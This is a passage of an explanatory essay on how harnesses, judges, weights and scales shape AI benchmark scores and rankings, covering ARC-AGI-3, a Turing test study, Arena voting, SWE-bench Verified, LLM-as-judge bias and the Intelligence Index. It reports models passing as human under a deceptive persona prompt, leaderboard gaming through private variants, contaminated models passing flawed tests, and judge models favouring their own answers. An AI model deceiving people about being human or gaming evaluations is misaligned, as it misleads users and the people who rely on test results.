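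The leaderboards are not directly comparable, and one of Frieder's selected entries switched after six hours to a version of the model that had extra training, though not on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many choices working together, so it cannot be credited to the harness alone. But it shows that a fairly small model can score highly when people put enough work into everything around it.

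More elaborate software does not always help. ARC Prize describes an entry that won third place in an earlier round of the competition with an ordinary open model. Its author had built a system that proposed several actions and chose among them, with an option to favor safe moves when the model's confidence was low, but the best run had all of this turned off.

### One setup for everyone, or the best for each

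Testers can respond to these problems by giving every model the same setup or by looking for each model's best setup.

Testing models with a common setup is a good way to compare them under those conditions. It is cheap, outsiders can repeat it, and no developer gains an advantage by assigning more engineers to the test. The results may not apply under other conditions, as Fable and Astra show. The setup's designers also have to decide what to leave out, and a restriction that seems neutral can hurt one model more than another.

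Testing each model with its best setup comes closer to measuring competence, and it suits people who want to know what a model could do with skilled users. But testers can only use the best setup found so far. In July 2026 the best official result for Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 was 30.16%, but a score of 99.95% soon followed, suggesting that the earlier result was not the limit of its ability. Scores also depend on how much effort developers put into the setup. If one developer spends six months on a harness and another spends a weekend, the difference in scores partly reflects the time they spent.

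Testers could limit this by giving every developer the same budget and the same few weeks to adapt a harness on the public games, then running the finished systems once on games that only the testers have seen. Zhang and colleagues similarly gave all their models the same practice examples in training. Such a test would still score each model together with its harness, but every developer would have had the same chance to fit the two together.

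A company that plans to use a model inside its own software needs a trial in that software more than it needs either number. It could run two or three candidate models there, several times each, with the spending limit it expects to set. If the ranking stays the same when the company changes the prompt or the memory settings, it has some reason to trust the ranking. Otherwise, the choice of settings deserves as much attention as the choice of model.

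## How scores change with the judge

Even if every tester used the same harness, a person or program would still have to decide which answers were good. Judges can disagree because one has made a mistake, such as overlooking an error in a calculation, or because they have different standards, such as when one gives marks for neat working and another looks only at the result.

Two judges may score the same performance differently because one overlooked a slip or because one cares more about neatness. Giving both judges all the facts helps to tell these cases apart. An examiner who overlooked a slip will change the mark when somebody points it out, but a disagreement about the value of neatness will remain. Mistakes make a score less reliable, but there is still a correct score to find. Only disagreements that remain once both judges have all the facts support the claim that the quality of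 a performance depends on the audience.

### Which one is the person?

In the Turing test, the judges are people who talk to the machine. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a version in which a questioner exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen, and after at most five minutes had to say which was the person. The players were 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They played 1,023 games that counted.

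GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B each played with two different prompts. The plain one told the model to convince the questioner that it was human, and gave it background such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to act as an introverted 19-year-old who liked internet culture and mostly replied in fewer than five words. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included GPT-4o and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The table shows how often questioners picked the program as the human:

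| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, plain | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without any change to the model. The persona prompt included the instruction that it did not have "expansive world knowledge", so GPT-4.5 did better by showing less knowledge. A perfect imitation would win only half its games, because the questioners would be guessing. GPT-4.5 won 73%, so the questioners were noticing some difference between it and real people but taking that difference as a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human.

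Questioners made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often cited the style of the messages and the flow of the conversation as reasons for their verdicts. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they did not expect an AI to be so rude, which helps explain how it did as well as GPT-4o. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system is and does not directly measure intelligence.

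All six programs did better with the Prolific group, but the human witnesses also differed between the groups. They came from the same group as the judges, and the undergraduates could ask about things like lunch spots on campus. Jones and Bergen count a program as passing if it does not win significantly less than half its games. By that rule, both models with the plain prompt passed with the Prolific group and failed with the undergraduates. The rule is easier to meet with fewer games. GPT-4.5's 42% came from 76 games, and the same percentage over 300 games would have failed.

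Every game had a right answer, since only one witness was human. When one group of questioners did better than another, it had made fewer mistakes about the same question. Nobody had to say whether a program was intelligent, so the results don't support Turing's 1948 remark about the observer's state of mind.

### From votes to a rating

Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, is the best-known public arena for comparing models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how it works. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

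A simple percentage of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates ratings for all the models together. On the scale familiar from chess, the probability that model A beats model B is

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

*R<sub>A</sub>* and *R<sub>B</sub>* are the two ratings. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a rival model in place of a benchmark. A 50-point lead means winning about 57% of votes, and a 100-point lead about 64%.

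The rating does not show whether voters agree. A model that wins 70% of its votes against a rival is 147 points ahead. That lead could mean that every voter is unsure and picks the model 70% of the time, or that 70% of voters always prefer its longer answers and the other 30% always prefer the rival's shorter ones. In the second case, the rating reflects the majority's taste, and the other 30% of voters would be better off with the rival.

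*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) looked for such differences in about 136,000 votes from 2025, and illustrates how preferences vary with the language of the prompt. Language was the only information available about the voters. It is an imperfect guide to their standards, because a model may write well in English and badly in Polish, so the two groups could rate it differently while applying the same standard.

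### Length and layout

Arena voters tend to prefer longer answers. To measure this, Arena's operators added features such as length and formatting to the rating model. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports coefficients of 0.2381 for answer length and 0.0290 for headings. If two models are otherwise equal, a one-unit advantage on the length measure raises a model's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, while a one-unit advantage on the headings measure raises it to less than 51%.

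The operators also calculate ratings that control for style, emoji and emotional tone. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. An earlier adjustment by LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran the site at the time, moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for first place on hard prompts.

Whether these adjustments make the ranking more accurate depends on why people vote the way they do. Some may prefer headings because they make an answer easier to use, in which case layout is part of the answer's quality, while others may mistake length for care. Arena acknowledges that deciding what to control for is partly a matter of interpretation. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examined about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government, and found that bold text and varied vocabulary had the most stable links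 with winning. But models that use a varied vocabulary may also give better answers, so these links do not show what persuaded the voters.

Some votes are plainly mistakes. Surge AI describes one in which the winning answer made up a line for Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Most people who asked about the film would presumably change their vote if they knew. Surge disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes it checked, but it sells data for AI training and evaluation, so it benefits if people distrust free votes. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues more generally that votes reward answers that seem helpful and do much less to penalize false ones.

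Judges' standards can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that Arena's voters have become more demanding. Arena is a good place to look for this change because many of its models are fixed versions, and voters don't know which models they are judging. If standards rose generally, the better of two answers would still win, but more voters could choose "both are bad." However, the voters and their prompts also change, and harder prompts could produce more bad answers even if standards stayed the same.

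### Twenty-seven versions of a model

Developers can also test several models on voters and publish only the winner. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Arena leading up to the release of Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with Meta on the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice to show how chance could help a developer. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena's *Our response* objects that the uncertainty intervals overlap, so the difference is noise. That is true, but a developer who can keep the higher score benefits from noise. With this experiment's uncertainty of about 21 points either way, the best of 27 identical copies would score, on average, about 21 points above the model's true score.

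The two sides give very different figures for the gain from testing several versions and choosing the best. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, although a summary in the same paper still gives about 100 points for 10. Arena calculates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says even this disappears as new votes come in. It also points out that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. If voters do like some versions more than others, part of the gain is real.

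A version of a model that voters prefer may not be more capable. Singh and colleagues trained models with different amounts of Arena data. When the share of Arena data rose from none to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little. Arena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result does not show how much human votes would change. In Singh and colleagues' data, ArenaHard rankings closely match Arena rankings across existing models, but that match may not hold for a model trained specifically on this kind of data.

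Arena also says its policy on private testing has been public since March 2024, and that any developer may test privately if there is capacity. The software developer Simon Willison thought Arena's first replies avoided addressing the problem of hidden scores. In *Our response*, Arena promises to label a score provisional until it has 2,000 new votes, if the developer tested more than 10 versions in parallel. That would remove most of the effect of luck, but developers could still choose the version that best suits the voters.

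### Working code and acceptable code

A program that marks answers isn't swayed by mood or style, but people decide what it checks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model reads a report of a problem and changes the code, and a program then runs tests that the model has not seen. Many of these tests were part of the developers' own fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% had flaws serious enough to make them very hard or impossible to pass fairly. In 35.5%, the tests required particular details that the task did not. One test required a function to be named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution with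 a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description did not mention. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems number about 82 of the 500, or 16%. A model that solved everything else and none of these would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Models that have seen the solution in training can pass some of the flawed tests, even though those tests reject other correct work. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included details of a later release of the software.

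The tests also pass code that the people in charge of a project would not accept. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes written by AI. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it means adding it to the project.) The reviewers did not know who had written each change. An earlier METR comparison covered only 18 tasks and used METR's own staff as reviewers.

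METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a rate of 34%, for example, would get 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 points below the tests' scores, down from 35, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

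Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code. Those changes should have failed the tests, since the test writers also wanted working software. Others worked but were too long or did not follow the project's conventions. The maintainers rejected changes even though METR had told them that the changes had passed an automated grader, which is good evidence that they applied a different standard, based on whether the project should have to maintain the code. This standard also affects models unequally, since METR found GPT-5 much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

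METR warns against treating the gap as a limit on what models can do. The models in the study had one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas human developers usually can. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

Cognition, which makes coding agents, has tried to build the maintainer's standard into a benchmark called FrontierCode. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask whether the maintainer would merge a change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark combines hidden tests with criteria that maintainers wrote, including style and the project's conventions. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026, and the next month Claude Fable 5.2 led Anthropic's published comparison with 49.1%.

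A written list should reduce the inconsistency that METR saw when maintainers reviewed old changes. But it also records what certain maintainers wanted at one time, and maintainers of other projects might reasonably want something else. A score of 49.1% therefore describes how often the model's work meets the standards of the projects in the benchmark. For a software company with similar standards, that is more useful than a count of passed tests.

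### Models as judges

Many testers now use one language model to grade another because it is cheaper and faster than asking people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, summarizes the evidence on how well this works. In early tests on general conversation, strong models agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time. If there are two equally likely choices, guessing would produce 50% agreement, so 80% is a little over halfway from guessing to perfect agreement.

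How closely a judge agrees with human raters depends on the task and on the raters' expertise, so a result from casual conversation may not carry over to medicine. A judge can also be consistent but poor. In one study that the dental paper cites, two small models gave highly repeatable marks that correlated only weakly with a human panel's. Some judges also change their preference when the same two answers swap places, which no difference in standards could justify.

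Judges also tend to prefer their own writing. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes research that found a similar preference for other models from the same developer and for models that behave similarly. But a strong model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. Some researchers therefore use tasks with checkable answers to see whether a judge still prefers its own answer when that answer is wrong. Artificial Analysis uses judges from three companies, which should reduce favouritism towards any one developer but would not remove a preference that all three share, such as one for a familiar style.

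Small errors can change a ranking if they are different for different models. If a judge recognizes a share *a* of a model's real wins and a share *b* of its real losses, it will report a win rate of

$$p=a\theta+(1-b)(1-\theta)$$

where *θ* is the true rate. Suppose model A truly wins 50% of its comparisons and comes from the judge's own family, so the judge recognizes 90% of its wins but only 70% of its losses. The reported rate is 60%. Model B truly wins 55%, and the judge recognizes 80% of both its wins and its losses, which gives 53%. B is better, but A comes out seven points ahead.

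Testers can estimate *a* and *b* from a sample that people have also judged, then solve the equation for *θ*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) tested a correction on six models from Chatbot Arena, using a tenth of the data for calibration. The correction reduced the bias for all six. The paper also found that uncorrected verdicts could distort the ranking. Its "true" win rates come from Arena's voters, so the correction moves the judge's scores closer to those voters' preferences, including their preference for long answers.

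### A panel to verify AGI

OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft long gave AGI a legal meaning, because some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had achieved it. For a few months, experts were due to judge whether it had. Willison (2026) follows the clause from 2019 in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies' undisclosed agreement defined AGI by whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit, rather than by the definition in OpenAI's charter.

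That test would be easier to apply, but it measures commercial success rather than capability. A moderately capable system could pass if it sold well, while a far more capable one could fail if competition kept prices low. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified one or until 2030, whichever came first.

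The panel no longer seems to have a role. In February 2026 the companies said the definition and process had not changed, but they amended the agreement again in April. OpenAI (2026) now describes its payments to Microsoft as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and the announcement does not mention AGI or a panel. Willison and the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) conclude that the clause is gone. OpenAI's president said in September that he thought AGI had arrived, and no panel had to confirm it.

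A panel could have settled the question under the contract even if its members were wrong about intelligence. Its verdict would have been better evidence about the system if the companies had published the standard and the experts had explained how they applied it. Without that information, a split vote could have meant either that some members had misread the results or that the members defined AGI differently.

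### Answers that need almost no judge

Some tasks leave judges very little to decide. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or a model writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules. The result is the same whatever people think of the proof's style or author. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, and the program doesn't check whether the theorem was worth proving.

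These tasks show that judging success does not always depend on an audience, but they cover only a small part of what people usually mean by general ability. The educated-adult standard gives mathematics 10 points out of 100, and many mathematical tasks require a number instead of a proof. Other domains include tasks with undisputed answers, such as repeating a list of digits, so the part that needs little judgment is larger than mathematics alone, but it does not include writing a good story or giving useful advice.

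Much paid work needs both automatic checks and human judgment. A program can check whether a spreadsheet adds up, but a client has to decide whether the report built on it is useful. The Remote Labor Index likewise needs people to compare an AI's freelance work with a professional's. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that even software tests often check for one particular change instead of applying a neutral standard to any solution. Better tests can remove some of these errors, but they cannot determine how much a maintainer should care about tidy code.

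## How tasks, weights and scales decide a ranking

Even when nobody disputes how any answer was marked, someone has to choose the tasks, decide how much each one counts and put the results on a common scale. Artificial Analysis publishes these decisions for its Intelligence Index, so readers can see where its makers' values affect the total score.

### Inside the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of the index in October. It has nine tests in four categories, each with a quarter of the weight:

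| Category | Test | Tasks | Weight | Leader at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 91 | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| | AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 657 | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| | GDP.pdf (questions on long documents) | 100 | 5% | Muse Wonder Full |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes a maintainer would accept) | 132 | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
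| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 66 | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (research at the command line) | 70 | 15% | GPT-6 Astra |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset (research-level physics) | 40 | 10% | GPT-6 Astra |
| General | AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 3,000 | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| | HLE-Diamond (hard exam questions) | 1,000 | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall with 58 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55.

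The equal quarters give individual tasks very unequal influence. One physics question in CritPt carries as much weight as 50 questions in AA-Omniscience, and one office project carries as much as 33 of them. That may be sensible, since a project takes far more work than recalling a fact, but the ratios don't come from any measurement.

Artificial Analysis also gives 10% of the weight to answering factual questions correctly and 5% to not making up answers. A law firm that has to check every claim might reverse those weights. The total score doesn't include price. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task and GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.27, so a buyer on a tight budget could reasonably rank Sol first even though it scored three points lower.

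### When the tests change

Under version 3 of the index, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 shared first place with 73 points, according to AIgazine's *AI Model Index Shows Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Leading*. In January 2026, version 4 replaced several tests with tasks closer to paid work. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that the top models scored 50 or below on the new scale. Scores fell because the tests were harder, not because the models had become worse.

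Version 5 changed the gaps between models. The best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) trailed the leader by 3 points under version 4.3 and by 12 under version 5. That model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had announced but not yet released its parameters. It trailed the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, by 31 points on HLE-Diamond, 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science, 16 on CritPt and at least 18 on FrontierCode 2.0. All four tests were new or revised in version 5, and when each gap is multiplied by its test's weight in the overall score, together they account for at least 11 of the 12 points.

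Artificial Analysis also moved more of the index to private questions, which developers cannot train on. Open-weight models may have done well before partly because they had learned the public ones. But the two widest gaps are on tests with public questions, so Kimi is probably also weaker at the kinds of work that the new tests cover.

In September Artificial Analysis (2026) had dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because the best models had mastered it. It also left out 30 of CritPt's 70 questions, which seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. These decisions help separate the leading models, but an ability stops counting toward the score once all of them have it. They also widen the remaining score gaps. If Opus and Kimi both solved the 30 omitted questions, Kimi's 16-point deficit on the other 40 would be only about 9 points on all 70.

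### One pair of models, four measures

Different indices can also disagree about the same two models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were among the leading models of autumn 2026:

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, version 5 | 57 | at most 55 |
| ECI | 166 | 164 |
| ECI, software engineering only | 164 | 167 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 42% | at most 42% |

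(Artificial Analysis announced only the leading scores, so two of Fable's figures are upper limits.)

Astra ranks first on the general ECI and Fable ranks first on the software score because the general ECI also covers subjects such as mathematics, where Astra leads. The software score and FrontierCode cover the same field but seem to measure different things. FrontierCode uses the maintainer's standard and scores a change zero if it fails any essential check, while many other software benchmarks only check that the code works. The ECI gaps are also small enough that they could be noise, since similar models have had uncertainty intervals about six points wide.

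The two companies' November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are the top two on the ECI, and GPT-6.2 Astra is second on the Intelligence Index. But Claude Fable 5.2 leads on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well models learn unfamiliar games, which is only a small part of what the two indices cover.

### Benchmarks as voters

Someone who distrusts weights might try to avoid them by letting each test rank the models and then combining the rankings, as an election combines votes. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat tasks as voters and models as candidates. This brings in a famous theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. Applied to benchmarks, it concerns four conditions that a fair rule for combining rankings should meet:

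- **Any votes.** The rule produces a consistent overall ranking whatever order each test puts the models in. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- **Unanimity.** If every test puts A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- **Independence.** The overall order of A and B depends only on how each test orders those two, regardless of any other models.
- **No dictator.** No single test settles every comparison whatever the other tests find.

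Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four conditions once there are at least three models and two tests.

Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found an example in the results of older models on formal logic questions, counting accuracy, speed and brevity as one vote each. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Each model therefore lost to another by two votes to one, so none could come first. They found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects they searched.

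Many benchmarks instead count how often each model beats the others. This always gives a consistent order, but it violates independence. In an invented example, A beats B on three tests and loses to it on two. Then a third model, C, enters:

| | Order on three tests | Order on two tests | Wins for A | Wins for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without C | A, B | B, A | 3 | 2 |
| With C | A, B, C | B, C, A | 6 | 7 |

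Adding a single model to a ranking can make one existing model overtake another, even though every test still orders those two as before. Gordienko and colleagues found that this could happen in 44 of the 57 subjects. In one subject, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already ranked, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

These failures occur only when the tests disagree in certain ways. If every test gave the same order, any sensible rule would return it. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting also works when the models can be arranged along a line, perhaps from the quickest to the most accurate, so that each ranking has a top point on the line and places models lower the further they are from it. This condition held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and criteria they tried. Arrow's "any votes" condition may therefore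 be stricter than a benchmark needs in practice.

### What an average costs

Averaging scores, as the Intelligence Index does, avoids Arrow's result because the theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. An average always gives a consistent order and respects unanimity, and adding another model doesn't change the order of the existing ones. It still technically breaks the independence condition, because a wider gap on one test can change the overall order even when the order on every test stays the same.

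A weighted average has to treat a point on one test as equal to a point on any other, after weighting. A test with widely spread scores therefore has more influence than its weight suggests. HLE-Diamond and CritPt each have a weight of 10%, but HLE-Diamond contributes 3.1 points to Opus's lead over Kimi and CritPt only 1.6. In an extreme case, one test with a very wide spread could decide nearly every comparison. Zhang and Hardt add that an average rewards progress on tests where points are easy to gain.

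A model's score on the Intelligence Index also depends on other models through the choice of questions. Once Artificial Analysis has fixed the questions, adding a new model does not change other models' averages on most of the tests. But the company dropped GPQA Diamond and 30 of the CritPt questions because other models had succeeded on them. AA-Briefcase, which has 15% of the weight, uses ratings from direct comparisons between models, so those scores also depend on which models are compared.

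### Diverse tests, unstable rankings

Zhang and Hardt also measured how easily rankings change. They gave each benchmark a diversity score, from 0 if all its tasks produce the same ranking of models to 1 if the rankings do not agree at all. For benchmarks that average scores, they simulated replacing part of a task's answer key with random answers, which pulls the models' scores on that task closer together but keeps their order. They then searched for the share of random answers in each task that would change the overall ranking most.

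SuperGLUE, a set of fairly similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and the worst mixture reversed the order of 12% of model pairs. OpenLLM, which combined mathematics, science questions and common sense, had a diversity of 0.82, and 54% of its pairs could be reversed. Across the benchmarks, diversity and the share of reversed pairs correlated at 0.96. Zhang and Hardt also tested 11 benchmarks that count wins. In more than half of them, adding weaker models could move one of the leaders at least halfway through the leading group.

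The paper's term "irrelevant" understates these changes to tasks, because the search could make up to about 99% of a task's answers random, which nearly deletes the task. This amounts to choosing new weights after seeing the results. Some trade-off is also unavoidable, because weights can change the order only where tasks disagree. However, milder changes also affected the ranking, since one model on OpenLLM could move 45% of the way through it even when every task kept at least half of its original answers.

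A wider range of tasks makes it more plausible that a score covers general ability, but if the tasks rank systems differently, it also makes the overall ranking depend more on the weights.

### What is a point worth?

A 2026 post, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale, one on which equal steps stand for equal amounts, as they do in degrees Celsius. Benchmark scores usually get the order right, since a model with a higher score is probably better at whatever the test measures. But the size of the gap does not reliably show how much better it is. For example, someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who gets 4.

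Two improvements on a benchmark show the difficulty:

| How to measure the gain | From 50% to 73% | From 88% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 23 | 7 |
| Share of failures removed | 46% | 58% |
| Units on the ECI's curve, with a slope of 1 | about 1 | about 1 |

The first gain is larger in points and the second removes more of the failures, but they count as equal on the ECI's curve. According to the post, this curve is a convention, and other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark results just as well. A different curve would change the distances between models but not the broad picture. Epoch AI's scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order, so the order alone contains most of what the index shows.

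Other scales have similar problems. An arena rating gives the odds of winning, but a model that beats another 1,000 times for every loss isn't 1,000 times better at coding. If each extra hour on METR's time horizons meant the same gain in capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all the progress before it. Hours are still a useful unit for deciding which jobs to hand over to a model. Benchmark makers also keep designing tests to separate the latest models, so a steady rise on an index may partly reflect the tests they choose.

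The scale can decide which model ranks first. Suppose model A scores 95% on one test and 50% on another, while model B scores 88% and 73%. A does better on the first test and B on the second by every method here, but the overall ranking differs. B has the higher average, 80.5% to 72.5%. On the ECI's curve they are level, because A is three units above the first test's difficulty and equal to the second's, while B is two units above the first and one above the second. A is better for a user who needs only one of the two tasks to succeed, because it fails both 2.5% of the time and B 3.2%, if the failures are independent.

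### Hardt's defence of rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, thinks ranking models is one thing benchmarks can still do well. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed. He summarizes his new book's case in the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems).

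Hardt's evidence comes mostly from image recognition. For about a decade, researchers competed on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They put the test questions online and repeatedly tuned their models against them, which statistics textbooks warn against. Models that did better on ImageNet still did better elsewhere. Researchers also built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that has little in common with ImageNet except its size, and trained the main designs of the period on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. But their accuracy did not carry over, even between similar datasets. He concludes that rankings, rather than scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

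A ranking is enough for a researcher choosing between two designs, but a hospital needs to know how often a system will miss a tumour. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* makes this distinction, calling a benchmark a compass when people use it to find the direction of progress and a certificate when they use it to vouch for a level of performance. The ImageNet results support using ImageNet as a compass.

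Results from ImageNet don't transfer easily to a general score for language models, as Hardt says. ImageNet had one task and one measure of success, so nobody had to combine disagreeing tests. Its model designs could also be retrained on the same data, whereas developers of language models use different and mostly undisclosed training text. Hardt's remedy for that difference is to prepare models equally, as he and his colleagues did with their 61 models, which made benchmarks agree much better. A general score still needs weights where the benchmarks disagree.

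### Right once or right every time

A benchmark maker also has to decide what counts as success when a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark about this that Google DeepMind released in November 2026. The benchmark has 544 prompts that most people would find easy, arranged in families of four closely related versions. In one prompt, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front that have no steam rising from them.

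The top five models all scored 100% when one success per family was enough, but between 80.5% and 92.4% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and related versions. The stricter scoring breaks the five-way tie, and *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) gives the resulting order, with GPT-6.2 Astra first, GPT-6.2 Sol second and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon third.

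The rule can also reverse an order, as an invented example shows. The steady model always solves 90% of the questions and never solves the rest. The erratic model has a 95% chance on every question, each time it tries:

| What counts as success | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 90% | 95% |
| At least one of four attempts | 90% | almost 100% |
| All four attempts | 90% | 81% |

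A programmer who can test each answer and ask again would prefer the erratic model. A company that sends answers straight to customers might prefer the steady one, particularly if it knows which questions not to give it. The models' abilities are the same in every row, and the choice between rows depends on how much harm a mistake does.

These scores depend on how the questions were selected. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from early 2026 had failed it at least once in four attempts, and only if such a failure would look absurd. Rojas infers that the best model still fails about one easy question in thirteen, but that figure applies to families of questions chosen because models had trouble with them. The failure rate for easy questions in general is probably much lower. The choice of subjects also matters. Visual perception accounted for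 73% of the wrong answers, so a text-only version might separate the models much less.

### Rankings that survive disagreement

People who defend general scores can reply that not every comparison depends on such choices. Suppose three models have these marks:

| | Coding | Science | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Model Y | 70 | 65 | 50 |
| Model Z | 60 | 60 | 65 |

X dominates Y, meaning that it beats Y in every column. It therefore ranks higher under any positive weights, so a programmer and an office manager can agree on the order even if they disagree about which tasks matter most. X still dominates Y after any change of scale that keeps the order within each column, so the ranking does not require a point in coding to be worth a point in science.

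X does not dominate Z, because Z is better at office work. But X has the higher weighted average whenever office work gets less than two thirds of the weight. Most people choosing a general assistant would accept that limit, even if they could not agree on exact weights. Ranking X above Z on this basis is a weaker conclusion than dominance, because it relies on the marks being comparable across columns. Y and Z tie under equal weights, and reasonable people could disagree about which is better. Y is ahead whenever office work gets less than 25% of the weight, and Z is ahead whenever it gets more than 40%. In between, the order depends on how the remaining weight is split between coding and science.

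Dominance is a hard standard for the best models to meet. No model led all nine tests in version 5 of the Intelligence Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 12 points lower than Claude Opus 5.5 overall but beat it on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so a firm that needs only command-line work might choose Kimi. Chance can also hide dominance. If one model is truly better on all nine tests, and independently has an 80% chance of scoring higher on each, it will score higher on all nine only about 13% of the time.

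The makers of an index could publish, for each pair of models, the range of weights over which one model ranks above the other. A buyer could then check whether the weights she would choose fall inside that range.

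## What a score can support

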